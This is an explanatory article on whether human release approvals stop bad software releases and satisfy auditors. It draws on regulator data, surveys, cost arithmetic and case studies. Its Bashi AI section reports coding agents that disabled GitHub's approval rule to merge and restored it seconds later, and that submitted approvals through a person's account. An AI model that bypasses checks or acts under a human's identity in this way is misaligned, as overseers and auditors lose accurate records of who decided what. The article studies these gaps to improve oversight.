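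The approver's screen may not show that any of this has happened. Her habit of trusting the process may have been sound when she formed it, when a release had three unreviewed changes, but she has no way to notice that the number is now 23.

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes can go in without human review, and track the code that people no longer read. The payments team could track this with a single line at the top of the approval page, "23 of 71 changes have had no human review", with last month's figure beside it.

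## Do release approvals stop bad releases?

A release approver may now be the first person to look at many of the changes in a release, but that doesn't mean she can catch the bad ones. The direct way to test whether she can would be to compare similar releases with and without an approval, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The existing evidence comes from a regulator's review, surveys of software teams, and a few recent studies of changes that caused incidents, and most of it concerns committees.

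### A million changes at financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, analysed over a million changes that firms made to their production systems in 2019. It took its main figures from 23 firms in wholesale finance, retail finance and insurance. The change advisory board (CAB) was one of the key controls on major changes, meaning those a firm classed as high in risk or impact. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year.

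Major changes still caused incidents more often than others. The firms deployed nearly 68,000 of them, which led to 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8%, compared with 1.6% for all changes. This doesn't show that the boards were useless, because firms send them the riskiest changes.

Firms rush emergency changes through approval, but only 1.5% caused a new incident, slightly less than the average. The FCA says an incident is often already open when engineers make an emergency change, so a botched fix may not count as a new one. Emergency fixes are probably also smaller than major changes. Even so, the figure gives no sign that shortening approval lets many bad changes through.

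Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had better results overall. The FCA scored firms partly on incidents per change, which favours firms that split their work into more changes, since ten faults in 200 changes is half the rate of ten faults in 100. This scoring effect can't explain the whole difference, because the FCA also counted how severe the incidents were and how long they lasted. But firms that described more of their work as DevOps, an approach usually associated with frequent releases, had a slightly higher failure rate, though the FCA says the sample was too small for a definite conclusion. With 23 firms, the same caution applies to most of these comparisons.

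### What a high approval rate can hide

Suppose a board reviews 100 major changes and rejects 8. If the 92 it approves fail at the FCA's average rate, about 3.5 of them cause incidents. The share of bad changes the board stopped depends on the 8 it rejected. If they were no riskier than the rest, it stopped about 8%, the same as rejecting 8 at random would on average. If 4 of the 8 would have caused incidents, it stopped more than half, with the same 92% approval rate.

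A board can also have an effect without rejecting anything. Engineers who expect awkward questions may rehearse the rollback, split the change in two, or withdraw it before the meeting. Similarly, PhD examiners pass nearly everyone, partly because supervisors hold back theses that aren't ready.

But anyone can defend any gate this way. A team that believes this argument should be able to show change requests that engineers withdrew or altered between submission and approval. It should also ask whether a checklist with the same awkward questions would have prompted the same preparation without a meeting.

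### What the DORA surveys measured

*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), a book from the DORA research programme, found that teams needing approval from someone outside the team, such as a manager or a CAB, had a change failure rate no better or worse than other teams. They also deployed less often, took longer to get changes into production and recovered more slowly from failures. The book calls external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". Teams with only peer review, or with no approval process, performed better (Warne, 2019, *Book review*). Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no difference (*Accelerate*, quoted in mattorb, *book thoughts and notes accelerate*). The data came from DORA's surveys of 2014 to 2017 (Octopus Deploy, *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*).

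DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* examined the question again with almost 1,000 new respondents. People whose organisations required a CAB or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the group with the lowest delivery performance. DORA also tested whether formal approval was associated with a lower change failure rate and found no evidence that it was.

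The respondents described their own organisations' processes and results. DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so it expects the sample to cover mostly organisations already familiar with DevOps. Everyone answered once, so these findings, like DORA's later ones on AI, can't show whether the practice or the result came first.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval boards than it sounds. DORA groups teams by how often they deploy, how long a change takes to reach production, how fast they recover, and how often changes fail. Waiting for a committee almost by definition makes changes take longer to reach production, and it usually makes deployments less frequent. A board could therefore push a team into the lowest group without letting through any more bad releases.

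The finding on failures is weak because the survey seems to have recorded failure rates in wide bands. The typical answer in each of the three better-performing groups was "0-15%". The FCA's rates of 1.6% and 3.8% would both fall inside that band, so the survey might not detect a board that halved the failure rate. The two sources don't count quite the same thing, since the FCA used incident tickets and DORA asked about one main service. The 2019 report also says that earlier research found heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which taken literally would mean fewer failures. This is probably a slip, since the next paragraph reports no such benefit.

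DORA also advises that adding approvals after a run of bad releases will make things worse. Its explanation, which is plausible and fits its survey data, is that approvals delay releases, delayed releases grow, and larger releases fail more often. But DORA also observes that organisations often add approvals because their releases have been failing, in which case struggling teams would have more approvals even if approvals did no harm. DORA adjusted for industry and company size, but a one-time survey can't adjust for how a team's releases were going before it added approvals. Old technology could also explain both the failures and the approvals, since the FCA found that firms with more of it had more failed changes, and those firms may well be more likely to require approvals.

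So the surveys are good evidence that outside approval slows teams down, but fairly weak evidence that it makes releases worse. The burden of proof is still on anyone who claims that boards make releases safer, since researchers looked for that benefit twice and didn't find it.

### A committee and an engineer at a gate

None of this evidence covers the approver of the payments release, because DORA asked about approval by an external body or a senior manager, and she is an engineer who works on the service. She can open the diff, ask Lena about the migration, and decide in ten minutes, while a committee may meet weekly and learn about the change from a form. DORA's current guidance says that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications, which is the main reason to expect the engineer to do better.

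Approval boards know some things that she doesn't, such as which other teams plan to deploy that evening. The FCA suggests that many boards perform a "flight control" role rather than checking quality. A board that approves 95% of changes is still useful if it keeps two of them from colliding. DORA also sees a role for boards in coordinating teams and weighing business risk against speed. The number of bugs caught is the wrong measure for a board that does this work.

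The engineer loses much of her advantage if the release grows to 71 changes and their authors have moved on to other work.

### Approved changes that still failed

More recent data comes from the Dutch bank ING, where a product owner must approve every change before it goes to production and the bank cancels any that aren't approved. Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Change*, analysed 175,000 changes from November 2022 to October 2023 and linked about 2.4% of them to serious incidents (the top two of five priority levels). That is around 4,000 approved changes. The figure can't show how many bad changes the approvers stopped, because it leaves out changes that never reached production.

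Kapel and colleagues trained models to predict which changes would cause incidents, and the best one outperformed the bank's existing rule-based risk scores. The written description of the change and details about the team were among its most useful inputs. So there were warning signs before deployment that the existing process wasn't fully using. But a sign such as "this team's changes often fail" is a reason to examine a change more closely, and a product owner could hardly reject a change on that basis alone.

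*SENTRY* (2026), which describes another prediction system, reports that many major incidents came from changes that had been assessed as low risk. It attributes this to questionnaires filled in by the person requesting the change, which reward people who know how to keep the score down. That is plausible, but low-risk changes are so numerous that they would cause many incidents even if everyone answered honestly. In the FCA's figures, the label "major" was informative, but major changes account for only 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents, or 19%. Even a perfect board that reviewed only major changes would have prevented none of the other 81%, although some of those incidents were surely minor.

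### What an approver needs in order to have an effect

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines four conditions that a person overseeing a system must meet to be effective. Jarmak turns them into questions that a team can ask about a running gate:

- *Causal power*: can she stop or change this exact release? For the payments service, a rejection would have to block every route to production, including the administrator's bypass and any script with its own credentials.
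- *Epistemic access*: can she see what she needs before the release takes effect? The plan to replace the database has to reach her before the database is gone.
- *Self-control*: can she use her own judgment, or do the queue and the deadline decide for her? Eight waiting colleagues and a ten-minute slot count against this.
- *Fitting intentions*: does she mean to check for the risk that the gate exists to catch? Jarmak suggests interviewing approvers about this, since she may think she is confirming the release date while her manager thinks she is checking for data loss.

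Jarmak acknowledges that the conditions come from philosophical argument and that no experiment has validated them. The last two are also hard to engineer, although *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that making the role more satisfying could improve people's intentions.

It is easy to test whether an approval gate can stop a release, and gates fail this test more often than one might expect. Jarmak found that scripts could bypass Jarmak's own approval queue when some of its components were missing. Another safeguard stopped enforcing its rule when a program it relied on wasn't installed. In an isolated copy of the system, a team can look for such failures by rejecting a release, letting a request time out, and removing each part the gate depends on. Jarmak warns against running the test in production, where a faulty gate would deploy the rejected release.

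The conditions act like links in a chain. As a rough model, the chance that the approver stops a bad release is

chance the fault is visible × chance she notices it × chance she acts on it × chance the rejection holds

With invented values of 50%, 40%, 50% and 100%, she stops 10% of bad releases. Making every fault visible would raise that to 20%.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) is more pessimistic. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, for example by having a judge decide whether to follow a computer's estimate that a defendant will reoffend. Green compared them with research on how people work with such tools, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then do harm by giving a false sense of security. They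 make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let its vendor shift the blame to the person overseeing it.

The comparison with software is imperfect, because a judge has little means of checking a risk score, while an approver can at least open a diff or read a plan. Green's remedy applies better to software. It would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. Similarly, whoever wants a release gate should name the faults it is supposed to stop and show that it stops some of them. Green doesn't conclude that governments should remove the human and trust the algorithm, and a team that finds its gate ineffective shouldn't assume that its tests are good enough.

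### When an approval pays for itself

Suppose the payments team knew how good its approver was. Whether the approval is worth having would then depend on a simple comparison:

q × d × L > C

Here q is the chance that a release is bad, d is the chance that the approver stops a bad release, L is the loss avoided by stopping it, and C is the cost of the review and the delay. The approval at least breaks even when d is C / (q × L) or higher.

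If q is 20%, about what the earlier arithmetic gave for a batch of 23, and L is $10,000, the expected loss per release is $2,000. An approval that costs $150 then saves money only if the approver stops more than 7.5% of bad releases. If q is 1%, the expected loss is only $100, so even a perfect approver would cost more than she saves.

The result is sensitive to C. Suppose everyone's time costs $90 an hour. Ten minutes of the approver's attention costs $15 if nobody is waiting, or $150 if nine colleagues stand idle. A committee might cost $600: two hours of paperwork, ten minutes of eight people's time, and a three-day delay to improvements worth $100 a day. The table shows the share of bad releases that each kind of approval would have to stop, with L at $10,000.

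| Cost of the approval | 20% of releases bad | 5% bad | 1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 0.75% | 3% | 15% |
| $150 | 7.5% | 30% | Can't pay |
| $600 | 30% | Can't pay | Can't pay |

Real committees can cost much more than $600. In Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, a manager at Morgan Stanley describes an engineer who documented 81 steps to create and approve the paperwork for a one-line change. (One of the article's authors sells software for automating such controls.) C should also include the cost of rejecting good releases. If 20% of releases are bad, and the approver rejects 2% of the good ones at a cost of $1,000 each, that adds about $16 to the cost of every approval.

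It isn't safe to assume that an approver will stop even 7.5% of bad releases. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands overall and about 5% late in a session. Those were permission prompts, not releases, but the results suggest that real people's catch rates can fall above or below 7.5%.

L is the loss that the rejection avoids, which may be much less than the full cost of a bad release. If the team can detect a fault and roll back in two minutes, rejecting the release saves little. But Kapel and colleagues cite estimates that an infrastructure failure may cost $100,000 an hour and the failure of a critical application up to $1 million. If L is $1 million, a $150 approval covers its cost even when only 1% of releases are bad, as long as the approver stops at least 1.5% of the bad ones.

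Approvers catch some kinds of fault more often than others, so it's more accurate to calculate q × d × L for each kind and add up the results than to use a single average. Suppose ordinary bugs affect 20% of payments releases and cost $10,000 each, and the approver catches 2% of them. Catching them is worth $40 per release. Suppose also that one release in 200 would destroy data worth $1 million. With the warning at the top of the page, she catches half of these, which is worth $2,500 per release and makes up nearly all of the approval's value. On the bare screen she catches none, and the remaining $40 doesn't cover the approval's $150 cost.

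This calculation can overstate a gate's value, because merge reviewers may relax when they know that someone else will check, which raises q. An approver who stops 15% of bad releases saves $300 per release if q stays at 20%. If her presence raises q to 22%, she saves only $130, which is less than she costs.

The gate may also be why releases are large. With an approver who catches one bad release in ten, a weekly release of 23 changes costs the payments team about $2,010 a week, including the expected losses and the $150. Without the gate, the team could deploy each change separately. If each change has a 1% chance of being bad, the team would expect 0.23 bad releases a week, so dropping the gate is cheaper as long as a bad single-change release costs less than about $8,700. That seems likely, because engineers can find the fault faster when only one change could have caused it, although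 this calculation leaves out rare disasters.

### Measuring how many bad releases the approver stops

The most convincing way to measure d would be to skip the approval for a random half of releases and compare the failure rates. Few teams release often enough to do this. If 20% of releases are bad and the approver stops a tenth of those, the share that goes wrong falls from 20% to 18%. Detecting a difference that small with the usual statistical confidence takes about 6,000 releases in each half, which is more than a century of weekly releases. A bank like ING, with 175,000 changes a year, would need about 61,000 in each half because its serious incidents are rarer. It could finish in a year, but its regulators might not allow the experiment.

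Everyone else has to combine weaker methods, starting with the reasons for rejection. The form should record whether the approver objected to the content, the timing or a missing authorisation, and the team should note what it changed before resubmitting. If the team resubmits the release unchanged and it runs without trouble, the rejection was probably a false alarm. Changes made at the approver's request are also evidence that the review has an effect. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query but only after correcting it, so the approval rate is 100% even though the review matters each time. To measure the delay that approvals cause, DORA suggests tracking how long changes wait, separately for low-, medium- and high-risk changes.

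Suppose that in a year of weekly releases the approver stops one bad release, and ten other bad ones reach production. Her catch rate is 1 in 11, or 9%, just above the break-even point of 7.5%. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to 41%. The team can tell that she isn't catching most bad releases, but not whether her catch rate is above the break-even point.

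Reading time is easier to collect. It can show that an approver didn't look at the changes, though not whether she understood them. If she approves a page of 23 changes within six seconds of opening it, she has almost no chance of catching a problem below the first heading. Jarmak cautions that a fast approval isn't necessarily negligent, since someone who followed the changes all week may need only a minute.

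A team can use past incidents to set an upper limit on d. For each incident that a release caused, the team retrieves what the approver saw at the time and checks whether the fault was visible. If only three of ten incidents left any trace on the page, an approver using that page could have stopped at most 30% of them, and the team needs to improve the page before it works on how approvers review.

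Judging whether approvals stop bad releases requires knowing which change caused which incident. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Prime Video, describes one way to find out. Engineers there must write a report after each incident that names the commits responsible. The researchers started with 377 reports of incidents caused by changes, used a language model to extract the commits, and asked experts to check the 2024 links between commits and incidents by hand.

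A fault is easy to see once everyone knows what broke, so a fairer test is to mix the pages from bad releases with pages from harmless ones and ask an engineer who doesn't remember them to approve or reject each. The Prime Video researchers trained their models on one bad commit for every 19 clean ones, which would be a realistic mix for a person too. The test will probably still make the page look more useful than it is, for the same reason that radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic.

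Drills come closest to the real decision. The team plants a fault in a copy of a release, such as a plan that deletes a storage bucket, and sends it through the normal approval page using a gate that can't deploy to production. The team should tell approvers that drills will happen during the quarter, but not when. Secret tests would damage trust, and an approver who discovers one may dismiss real warnings as tests. The announcement makes people more alert, so the catch rate in drills is best treated as an upper estimate of the rate for real releases.

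A team needs a fair number of drills, and the faults have to resemble the ones it worries about. If approvers catch the fault in 6 of 20 drills, the confidence interval runs from 12% to 54%, entirely above 7.5%. If they catch none, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. Running 20 drills among 50 real releases would lead an approver to expect bad releases, so it's better to spread the drills across several teams. If approvers miss most of the planted deletions even when they know drills are under way, they are unlikely to do better when there are no drills.

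## What do auditors need from a release approval?

The break-even calculations count only the faults that approvals stop. Many companies would keep the approval gate even if it stopped none, because they have to show an auditor that someone other than the author authorised each production change.

Segregation of duties comes from accounting. *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, from the IT auditors' professional association ISACA, explains that no employee should be able to both commit and conceal an error or fraud in the normal course of their work. An engineer who could write and deploy a change alone could send a cent of every refund to their own account and delete the log entries. Requiring a second person's approval makes this harder, unless that person approves everything.

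### What the texts ask for

In a SOC 2 examination, an outside accountant reports on how well a service company protects its customers' systems and data. The criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The criterion for changes, CC8.1, covers everything a company does with a change to its systems, data or procedures, from authorising and designing it to testing it, approving it and putting it into use.

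AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) lists "points of focus" under each criterion. Those for CC8.1 include processes for authorising changes before development, approving them before implementation, and handling emergency changes. A release approval comes too late to authorise development. Auditors don't have to assess every point.

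That edition's text on changes doesn't mention a second person. The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022, and the audit firm Wolf & Company says they now stress segregation of duties, so that nobody approves or tests their own work. Points of focus are still guidance, and *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) notes that SOC 2 doesn't prescribe two-person review.

In practice, a company writes its own control, such as "someone other than the author approves every release", and the auditor tests whether the company follows it. A team that believes the auditor insists on its release gate can check what its own company wrote. Some controls are demanding. Stacc's published control, *Deployment Approvals* (2024), requires an approver who understands what is changing and accepts the risk. An approver who sees only a hash can't understand what is changing.

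The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of US public companies to assess internal control over financial reporting every year, and section 404 requires larger companies' auditors to attest to that assessment. The Act doesn't mention deployments, but auditors examine them as part of IT general controls. *Process Elements*, a manual from the software vendor TIBCO, lists these controls as program development, program changes, computer operations, and access to programs and data.

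Program changes matter to auditors because financial controls depend on software. If a finance manager checks monthly revenue against a report from the payments service, her check is reliable only if the report is accurate, and an engineer who can change the service without anyone else's involvement can change the report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, criticised audit firms that had relied on such reports without testing the IT controls "important to the effective operation of the applications" behind them.

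### A signature is weak evidence of a review

That criticism appears in PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), which also covers management reviews, such as a finance chief comparing expenses with a forecast. The alert warns that checking whether someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. An auditor also can't conclude that a control works just because no errors turned up elsewhere, so a year without production errors wouldn't show that the payments team's approvals are effective.

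The alert distinguishes a control's design from its operation. The design is sound if the control, "operated as prescribed by persons possessing the necessary authority and competence", could prevent or detect a serious error. An approval that shows only a hash fails this design test as a check on content, however careful the approver is.

The alert tells auditors to consider mainly precision. The table shows how the alert's six factors apply to the bare screen and to the approval page designed earlier for the payments release.

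| Factor | Hash and button | Approval page |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of the review | Lets a release go ahead | Finds data loss and unreviewed changes |
| Level of aggregation | 23 changes as one identifier | Each change listed |
| Consistency | Every release | Every release |
| Connection to the risk | None | The plan names the database |
| Predictability of what to expect | Any hash looks as normal as another | An ordinary release deletes no stored data |
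| Criteria for looking further | None | A deletion, a conflict, or no independent human review |

The bare screen does well only on consistency, which is also the factor an auditor can most easily check from a list of approvals.

Testing a control's operation takes more work. In the alert's example, each branch's financial controller compares the branch's expenses with last year's and with the forecast, and investigates large differences. The auditor obtains the same figures, repeats the comparison, and checks whether the controller found the same differences and acted on them. To do this for release 9be47d1, the auditor would need to see what the approver saw, but a hash alone gives the auditor nothing to repeat.

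The auditor also has to test the program that produced the approval page, because the page's list of 23 changes is a system-generated report. The alert mentions audit firms that never tested the logic of the queries behind such reports. Even a careful review would be worthless if the query used the wrong baseline, like the one that showed one change instead of 24 after a rollback.

The alert applies to release approvals only by analogy, because it concerns financial reviews, and it is staff guidance rather than a rule. If a company claims only that two people took part in each release, a hash, two names and a time may be good evidence, and I expect many auditors would accept them. They might accept them for the stronger claim too. In the inspections that prompted the alert, 46 of 309 audits of internal control (15%) lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, and poor testing of management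 reviews was a frequent failing. So a clean audit report doesn't show that a team's approvals catch errors.

### When merge review is enough

The accounting firm Sensiba, in *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, says that at least two people should be involved in every code change. It gives four ways to achieve this:

- The system enforces peer review of each change.
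- The system enforces approval of each release before deployment.
- Developers have no access to release to production.
- Alerts report code changes and deployments, which is a last resort for small organisations.

A company can therefore use merge review as the authorisation, as DORA also recommends, and segregation of duties then doesn't require a release approval. But the company needs evidence that every change in the release was reviewed, since one unreviewed change out of 23 is enough for a fraud.

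Manji had to work out what that evidence should be. He is the technical lead and one of three engineers at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software and is preparing for a SOC 2 audit. He wrote a program that checks GitHub's records to see whether, for each merged pull request, someone other than the author approved the exact revision that was merged and the required tests passed on that revision before the merge. The program ignores approvals that GitHub dismissed or that the reviewer later replaced.

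Auditors need to check exactly which revision was approved. While the team was working under the approval rule, GitHub dismissed approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because the code had changed after approval. Reviewers approved 83 of those pull requests again before the merge. Someone counting approvals from an export could easily include the dismissed ones.

Manji's check also found merges that had bypassed the rule. Agents had switched off enforcement for individual merges, in one case setting the number of required approvals to zero, merging, and restoring it ten seconds later. In the five days before enforcement became permanent, 18 of 59 merges lacked the evidence. Reviewers later approved 14 of them but never approved the other four. Late approval under a recorded emergency procedure might satisfy an auditor, but a missing approval wouldn't. GitHub's settings page shows only the current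 rules, so an auditor who checked it in mid-October would have seen nothing wrong.

Even if every change passes this check, the release could still contain something that didn't. The company has to show that every commit in the release arrived through a reviewed merge. Manji compared the history of the main codebase with the list of merged pull requests and found seven commits that had skipped review, all from the repository's first two days. The company also has to show that it built the deployed artifact from the reviewed commit. It needs separate evidence for settings and manual changes that never pass through the repository.

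In the payments release, merge review would cover every change except #825, #829 and #831, which had no independent human review. Manji reports that when GitHub's own coding agent makes a change, GitHub likewise doesn't count the approval of whoever asked for it, which seems right. The release approver could be the missing second person for those three changes, provided she didn't run the agents herself and the page shows her which three they are.

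### When agents approve through people's accounts

All of these checks depend on an account representing a person, which was often not the case at Bashi AI. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel under his GitHub account. One session reviewed his colleagues' pull requests, checked that the tests had passed, and submitted approvals in his name. Others opened pull requests and merged them.

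The study covers 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, of which 657 showed signs of agent involvement. Enforcement stayed on from 3 October. After that, all 263 merges into the main codebase (excluding automatic library updates) met the usual standard, with a valid approval from a second account and passing tests on the exact revision. However, 71 of the 263 (27%) rested only on an approval that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried an agent's marker, so agents had helped build it and submitted its approval, while GitHub showed two people.

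The 71 approvals don't prove that 71 human decisions were missing, because Manji had made some of the decisions himself and told a session to pass them on. He had left others to the session. He kept no record of which were which, and he concludes that nobody can now reconstruct them.

| What an auditor might ask | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Which account approved, when, and which revision? | GitHub's records answer this |
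| Did the tests pass first? | GitHub's records answer this |
| Did a person or an agent submit the approval? | Saved session transcripts answer this for Manji's account only |
| Who decided to accept the change? | Nothing answers this |
| What did anyone read? | Nothing answers this, except what the engineers say |

Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so an auditor asking in December about a September merge would find none unless the team had saved copies. Manji had no transcripts from his colleagues' machines, so the other 192 merges aren't known to have been reviewed by a human either.

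A manager asked his two colleagues how they review. One rated themselves 3 out of 5 for having read and understood every changed line, and the other 4 out of 5. The first said, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." Review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, and this engineer checks their findings and decides whether to post it. Two people answering their manager's questions are weak evidence about reviewing in general, but their answers show that an approval can come from someone who hasn't read every changed line. The first engineer also approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded plain approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

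Release approval wouldn't have fixed this record. By the study's end, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production. They must have gone out in the three releases made after 3 October, so at least one release carried 15 or more of them. Each of those releases also had a valid approval from a second account. Manji expects an auditor to read all these approvals as his own, and he plans to disclose in the company's SOC 2 description that agents submitted them.

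The study covers one small company over a few weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the study with AI help. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the gap in the records will exist on any platform that identifies approvers only by account.

To fix this, he proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from a listed group of people, though the team hasn't tried this yet. A note saying "the lead decided this" proves little if the agent can write it, so the decision has to come through a channel that the agent can't use. A second factor on the approver's own phone, which DocSpring's gate could require, would be enough.

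### What to keep in the record

The platforms described earlier mostly keep a name, a time, an outcome and perhaps a comment. Suppose the payments approver, Nadia, rejects 9be47d1. The team reverts #815 and asks again, and she approves. A record that an auditor could use might look like this:

```
environment:  production
deploy:       sha256:b3f2…   built from 4be1d07
replacing:    sha256:41c7…   built from a1f3c20
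changes:      24 (the earlier 23, and #833 Revert #815), list saved
displayed:    approval page, copy saved, sha256:5c1e…
checks:       tests, run 4471, passed 15:05 on 4be1d07
              rule "no stored data deleted", passed 15:07
approved:     15:21 by Nadia, confirmed on her phone
valid:        22:00 to 22:30
reason:       "Read #825, #829 and #831, which had no independent
              review. Going out at 22:00 because #823 blocks payments
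              for about 7 minutes."
```

The digests connect the approval to what the servers run. The team should save the list of changes and the page instead of recomputing them later, because a later run might use a different baseline and people can edit pull request titles. The saved page can't prove that Nadia read it, but it lets an auditor repeat the review, for instance by checking whether the page flagged the three changes that nobody else had read.

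The approval record should list the run, time and revision for each check. At Bashi AI, a merge script once recorded four merges as passing when they hadn't, because it read a summary status instead of the required test. On 7 October, the required test changed from a single job to a group of jobs but kept its name, so "test passed" meant something different before and after. The record should therefore also describe or link to what each check contained when it ran.

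The reason is the only field that might show thought. An auditor can judge it quickly by checking whether the same sentence would have fitted the previous release, as "Looks good to me" would. Nadia's sentence wouldn't have. It also records that she decided on the content of three changes and on the timing, so nobody can later claim that she vouched for all 24 changes. But an agent could write an equally good reason in seconds, so the field is weak evidence of review without the confirmation on her phone. Requiring a reason for every release will probably produce many that just say "ok".

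Auditors also need a record that the people and agents it describes can't alter. The GitHub account that Manji's sessions used to approve changes could also switch off the approval rule. If the account that approves a payments release can also edit the gate's settings or log, an auditor has to consider that someone altered them. The team should therefore send the records, and every change to the gate's settings, to a store that approving accounts can't edit.

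## Which releases should a person approve, and how?

A company that can show an independent merge review for every change may not need release approvals to satisfy its auditor. It still has to decide whether a person should approve every release, some releases or none.

### Every release, some or none

At ING, a product owner approves every production change. In *Loop Engineering*, agents do most of the work, but people still control production releases. The best argument for human approval is that nobody can write a rule for a danger they haven't thought of. A person who sees #815 listed above #823 might notice that the migration would run on an empty database, even if no automatic check covers that combination. But the approver spends most of her time on harmless releases, which makes her more likely to miss the rare bad one.

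DORA would rely on merge review, automated tests and monitoring instead. *AI is approving our pull requests* describes roughly this approach at Intercom, which makes customer service software. The company deploys hundreds of times a day, on average 12 minutes after a merge, which leaves little time for a separate approver. The engineer who ships a change watches it go live and has to be ready to roll it back. Intercom argues that small, frequent releases are safer because engineers can understand and undo them more easily. It reports that downtime from breaking code changes fell 35% while deployments doubled, but it had no comparison group and made many other changes in the same nine months.

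This approach also needs merge reviews that work. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (2026), people at the web hosting company had approved over half of the pull requests in that repository without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. A team with those habits can't use its merge reviews to justify dropping its release gate.

Meta and Amazon's Prime Video used to freeze all changes during big events such as the holiday season or live football. Both found that the freezes held up many harmless changes, and they moved to having a person look only at risky ones. DORA also calls it a mistake to treat all changes equally. However, *Accelerate* found no benefit from requiring approval only for risky changes, and most incidents at the FCA's firms came from changes that nobody had classed as major, so this approach depends on identifying the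 risky changes correctly.

### Sorting the payments release

A program can sort changes with an ordered list of properties, applying the first row that matches:

| Property of the change | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its plan deletes stored data that nobody has shown they can restore, or its plan or test results are missing | Block | The approver can't fix this from her screen |
| It deletes, rewrites or locks stored data in some other way | Person | A rollback restores the code but not the data |
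| It changes permissions or network access | Person | Production looks normal until somebody abuses the change |
| It affects how the service charges, refunds or calculates money | Person | A payment of the wrong amount still succeeds |
| Only its author, an AI system or the person who ran the agent has reviewed it | Person | The approver is the first independent reader |
| None of these | Automatic deployment, in stages | Faults tend to show quickly, and a rollback undoes them |

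"Block" means somebody has to change something before anyone can approve. A named database owner could grant an exception, as with the policy rules for infrastructure plans.

A release gets the strictest outcome of any change in it. In release 9be47d1, #815 blocks all 23 changes, so customers wait for the refund fix because of a storage setting that has nothing to do with refunds. Splitting the release gives a better result:

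- #815 stays blocked until somebody arranges to carry the payment records across.
- #823, the migration, goes to a person in a release of its own. She has to judge one script and choose a quiet hour for it.
- Eight changes go to a person together. Five of them affect payments (#810, #811, #812, #816 and #817), and three lack an independent human review (#825, #829 and #831).
- The other 13 deploy automatically.

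The approver now has 75 seconds for each of the eight changes, nearly three times as long as before. Under the earlier break-even rule, her approval is also more likely to be worthwhile, because it covers the changes where a fault is more probable or would do more damage.

Splitting a release after the merges is awkward because the 13 harmless changes are scattered among the 23 commits. The team would have to assemble them on a separate branch and run the tests again on that combination. It's easier to sort each change before it merges. The harmless ones can then go out within minutes, while the risky ones wait as open pull requests or go out behind a feature flag, a switch that turns code on without another deployment. A flag wouldn't help with #815 or #823, which act on the database directly.

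A person should probably approve #829 even though it changes only test data, because a careless edit to the tests could let later faults through unnoticed. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta lets agents merge many routine changes without a human reviewer but excludes sets of agent instructions with "test" in their names, so that a person sees changes to the test infrastructure.

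### Risk scores

A risk score, from a model trained on past changes and the incidents they caused, can catch dangers that no written rule covers. Meta has scored its code changes this way for several years. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), a simple statistical model ranked changes by risk, and the riskiest 10% included 27.9% of those that had caused severe incidents. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026), a language model trained on Meta's own changes raised that share to over 40%. Teams can use the score to ask for more tests or another reviewer, or to block the change.

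Liu and colleagues put the share of changes that cause an outage at about 2 in 1,000, or about 20 in 10,000. Flagging the riskiest 1,000 of those 10,000 catches at least 8 of the 20 bad changes. If a person reads only the flagged changes, about one in 125 is bad, compared with one in 500 if she reads them all. This uses her time better, but bad changes are still rare enough for her to miss, and up to 12 of the 20 go through without her review.

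Engineers also ignored scores that came without an explanation. Liu and colleagues therefore highlighted the two blocks of code that most influenced the model, according to its attention weights. In 54% of cases, the highlights covered the lines that experts blamed for past outages, while marking 26% of the changed lines. That's about twice what highlighting at random would achieve, but an engineer who trusted the highlights would often look in the wrong place.

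The Prime Video study compared trained models with a general-purpose language model on 2,980 changes, 149 of which had caused incidents. The best trained model would have flagged roughly 127 changes, including 117 of those 149. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the code and six worked examples, caught about as many but flagged roughly 740 changes. Newer language models may well do better. Code complexity was a much better guide to risk than the number of changed lines, which was a poor one.

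The trained model's precision looks too good, because the researchers tested it on past changes without separating earlier from later ones. It could have learned from incidents that happened after the change it was judging. The researchers plan a trial alongside live deployments. The model also wouldn't help with #815, a one-word edit in a file that isn't in any of the three languages it covers. Scores and rules therefore complement each other, with scores covering complicated code and rules covering short edits that destroy a database.

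### Comparing new servers with old ones

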